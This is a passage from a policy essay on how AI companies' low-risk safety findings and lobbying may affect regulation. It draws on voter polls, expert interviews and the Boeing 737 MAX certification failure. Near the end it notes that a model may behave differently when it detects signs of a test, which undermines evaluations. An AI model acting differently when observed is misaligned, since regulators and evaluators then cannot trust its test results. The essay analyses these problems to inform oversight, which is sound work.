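The experiment differs from a developer assurance in several ways. The positive texts emphasised benefits, mainly energy savings in buildings, whereas a low-risk finding is a claim that a harm is unlikely. Scientists and journalists don't sell the product, so people may believe them more readily than they would a developer. People may also think differently about electricity use and biological weapons. The study is most useful here for showing that a message can greatly change what people believe about AI but have only a small effect on the rules they want.

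No published experiment seems to have measured how much a developer's low-risk finding changes support for regulating AI. A direct test would show one group the conclusion of a real system card, a second group the same conclusion from an independent evaluator, and a third group a promise of stronger safeguards. A control group would read nothing. The researchers would then ask everyone whether they support a specific rule, such as a duty to test models before release.

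### Whether the public believes the companies

Surveys suggest AI companies would struggle to persuade American voters that binding rules are unnecessary. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Similarly, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Wording may account for part of these margins, since support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question.

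One result from the same poll resembles the effect that Malhotra and colleagues found. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban, but only 38% did when the data centre would be subject to safety and other requirements. The milder option drew support away from the drastic one, but it was itself binding, so the poll does not show that a voluntary promise would have had the same effect.

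In another June poll, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), only 9.1% of American adults chose the answer that the companies' proposals were mainly designed to protect the public and that the companies were genuinely trying to prevent harm. People who doubt the companies' motives might also discount the companies' test results.

It is less clear whether trust in companies affects support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses American survey data from 2023, links greater trust in AI companies to less support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI needs regulation, although people who thought AI was riskier were more likely to agree. The two studies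 measured different things, and someone who trusts the companies could oppose a ban and still want some rules. Neither study can show that a reassuring statement would change anyone's mind, because both compared people who already held different views.

### How companies reach policymakers

A low-risk finding may matter more to legislators and their staff than to voters. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, as the first trials on chatbots and biological weapons were appearing. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups.

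The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider), which came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy such as private meetings came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and "information management" in nine. Information management covers both withholding information from officials and choosing which information to release.

A leader at a technology think tank described companies as selectively sharing examples of responsible practice, partly "to demonstrate a reduced need for regulatory intervention". That claim concerns promises and good conduct, but other interviewees described tactics that apply more directly to test results. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies choose the measures others use to judge harm, and that these measures can be misleading. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over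 technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. A legislator evaluating a dispute over a Bonferroni correction or a confidence interval would be in a similar position.

The study provides evidence of how companies try to influence policy, but not of how often they succeed. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the accounts of the companies' motives come from outsiders. The interviewer also showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms and asked which were most relevant. This probably produced more mentions than an open question would have. Interviews still suit the subject because much lobbying happens in private and leaves no public record.

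Wei and colleagues used the term "regulatory capture" only when industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest, so a decision not to regulate does not by itself prove capture. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. When they described what capture might look like, most feared rules that were too weak or missing. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

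Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) concluded more harshly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the largest AI companies' control over narrative and regulation significantly threatens the rule of law. Their claim concerns the companies' power as a whole, and low-risk findings are at most a small part of that power.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a well-documented case of a regulator relying on a company's own safety assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft type before airlines can fly it, but it doesn't have enough staff to check every part. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make certain safety checks on its behalf. FAA staff are supposed to concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous, so describing a system as routine in an assessment can reduce the attention the system gets.

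The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In the early design, MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and made the software active at lower speeds. MCAS could now act on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct any malfunction.

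The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change to its MCAS software. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In its 2020 report, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

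The sequence is relevant to AI because the reassuring assessment described an earlier version of the system. Once the FAA had treated MCAS as a limited feature, it needed someone to tell it that MCAS had become more powerful. The EU Code's rule for "similarly safe" models has the same weakness, because an official who never learns how a new model differs from the old one has no reason to ask.

The failure in this case was that the FAA did not notice when a delegated judgement needed another look, which is not an argument against all delegation. American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating much of its work, and a manufacturer's engineers often know more about an aircraft than any official could.

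The comparison with AI is weaker in other respects. The FAA already had binding rules and the power to keep the aircraft on the ground, so the case shows how a company's assessment can weaken supervision under an existing law, not how one could prevent a law from passing. American AI developers have no comparable federal approval to obtain, although Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create one. Unlike Boeing's authorised employees, the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI don't exercise a regulator's powers on its behalf.

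Aircraft engineers also have agreed methods for estimating how often a part will fail and how serious the failure would be. AI evaluators have no agreed method for estimating how likely a person is to get around a model's safeguards on purpose, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. An AI regulator that relied on a company's assessment would therefore have less to check it against than the FAA did.

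After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and investigators had flight recorders from both aircraft. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers. A developer could withdraw a hosted model, much as regulators grounded the plane, but could not withdraw an open-weight one. An attack planned with a model's help might also leave no record of which model the attacker had used.
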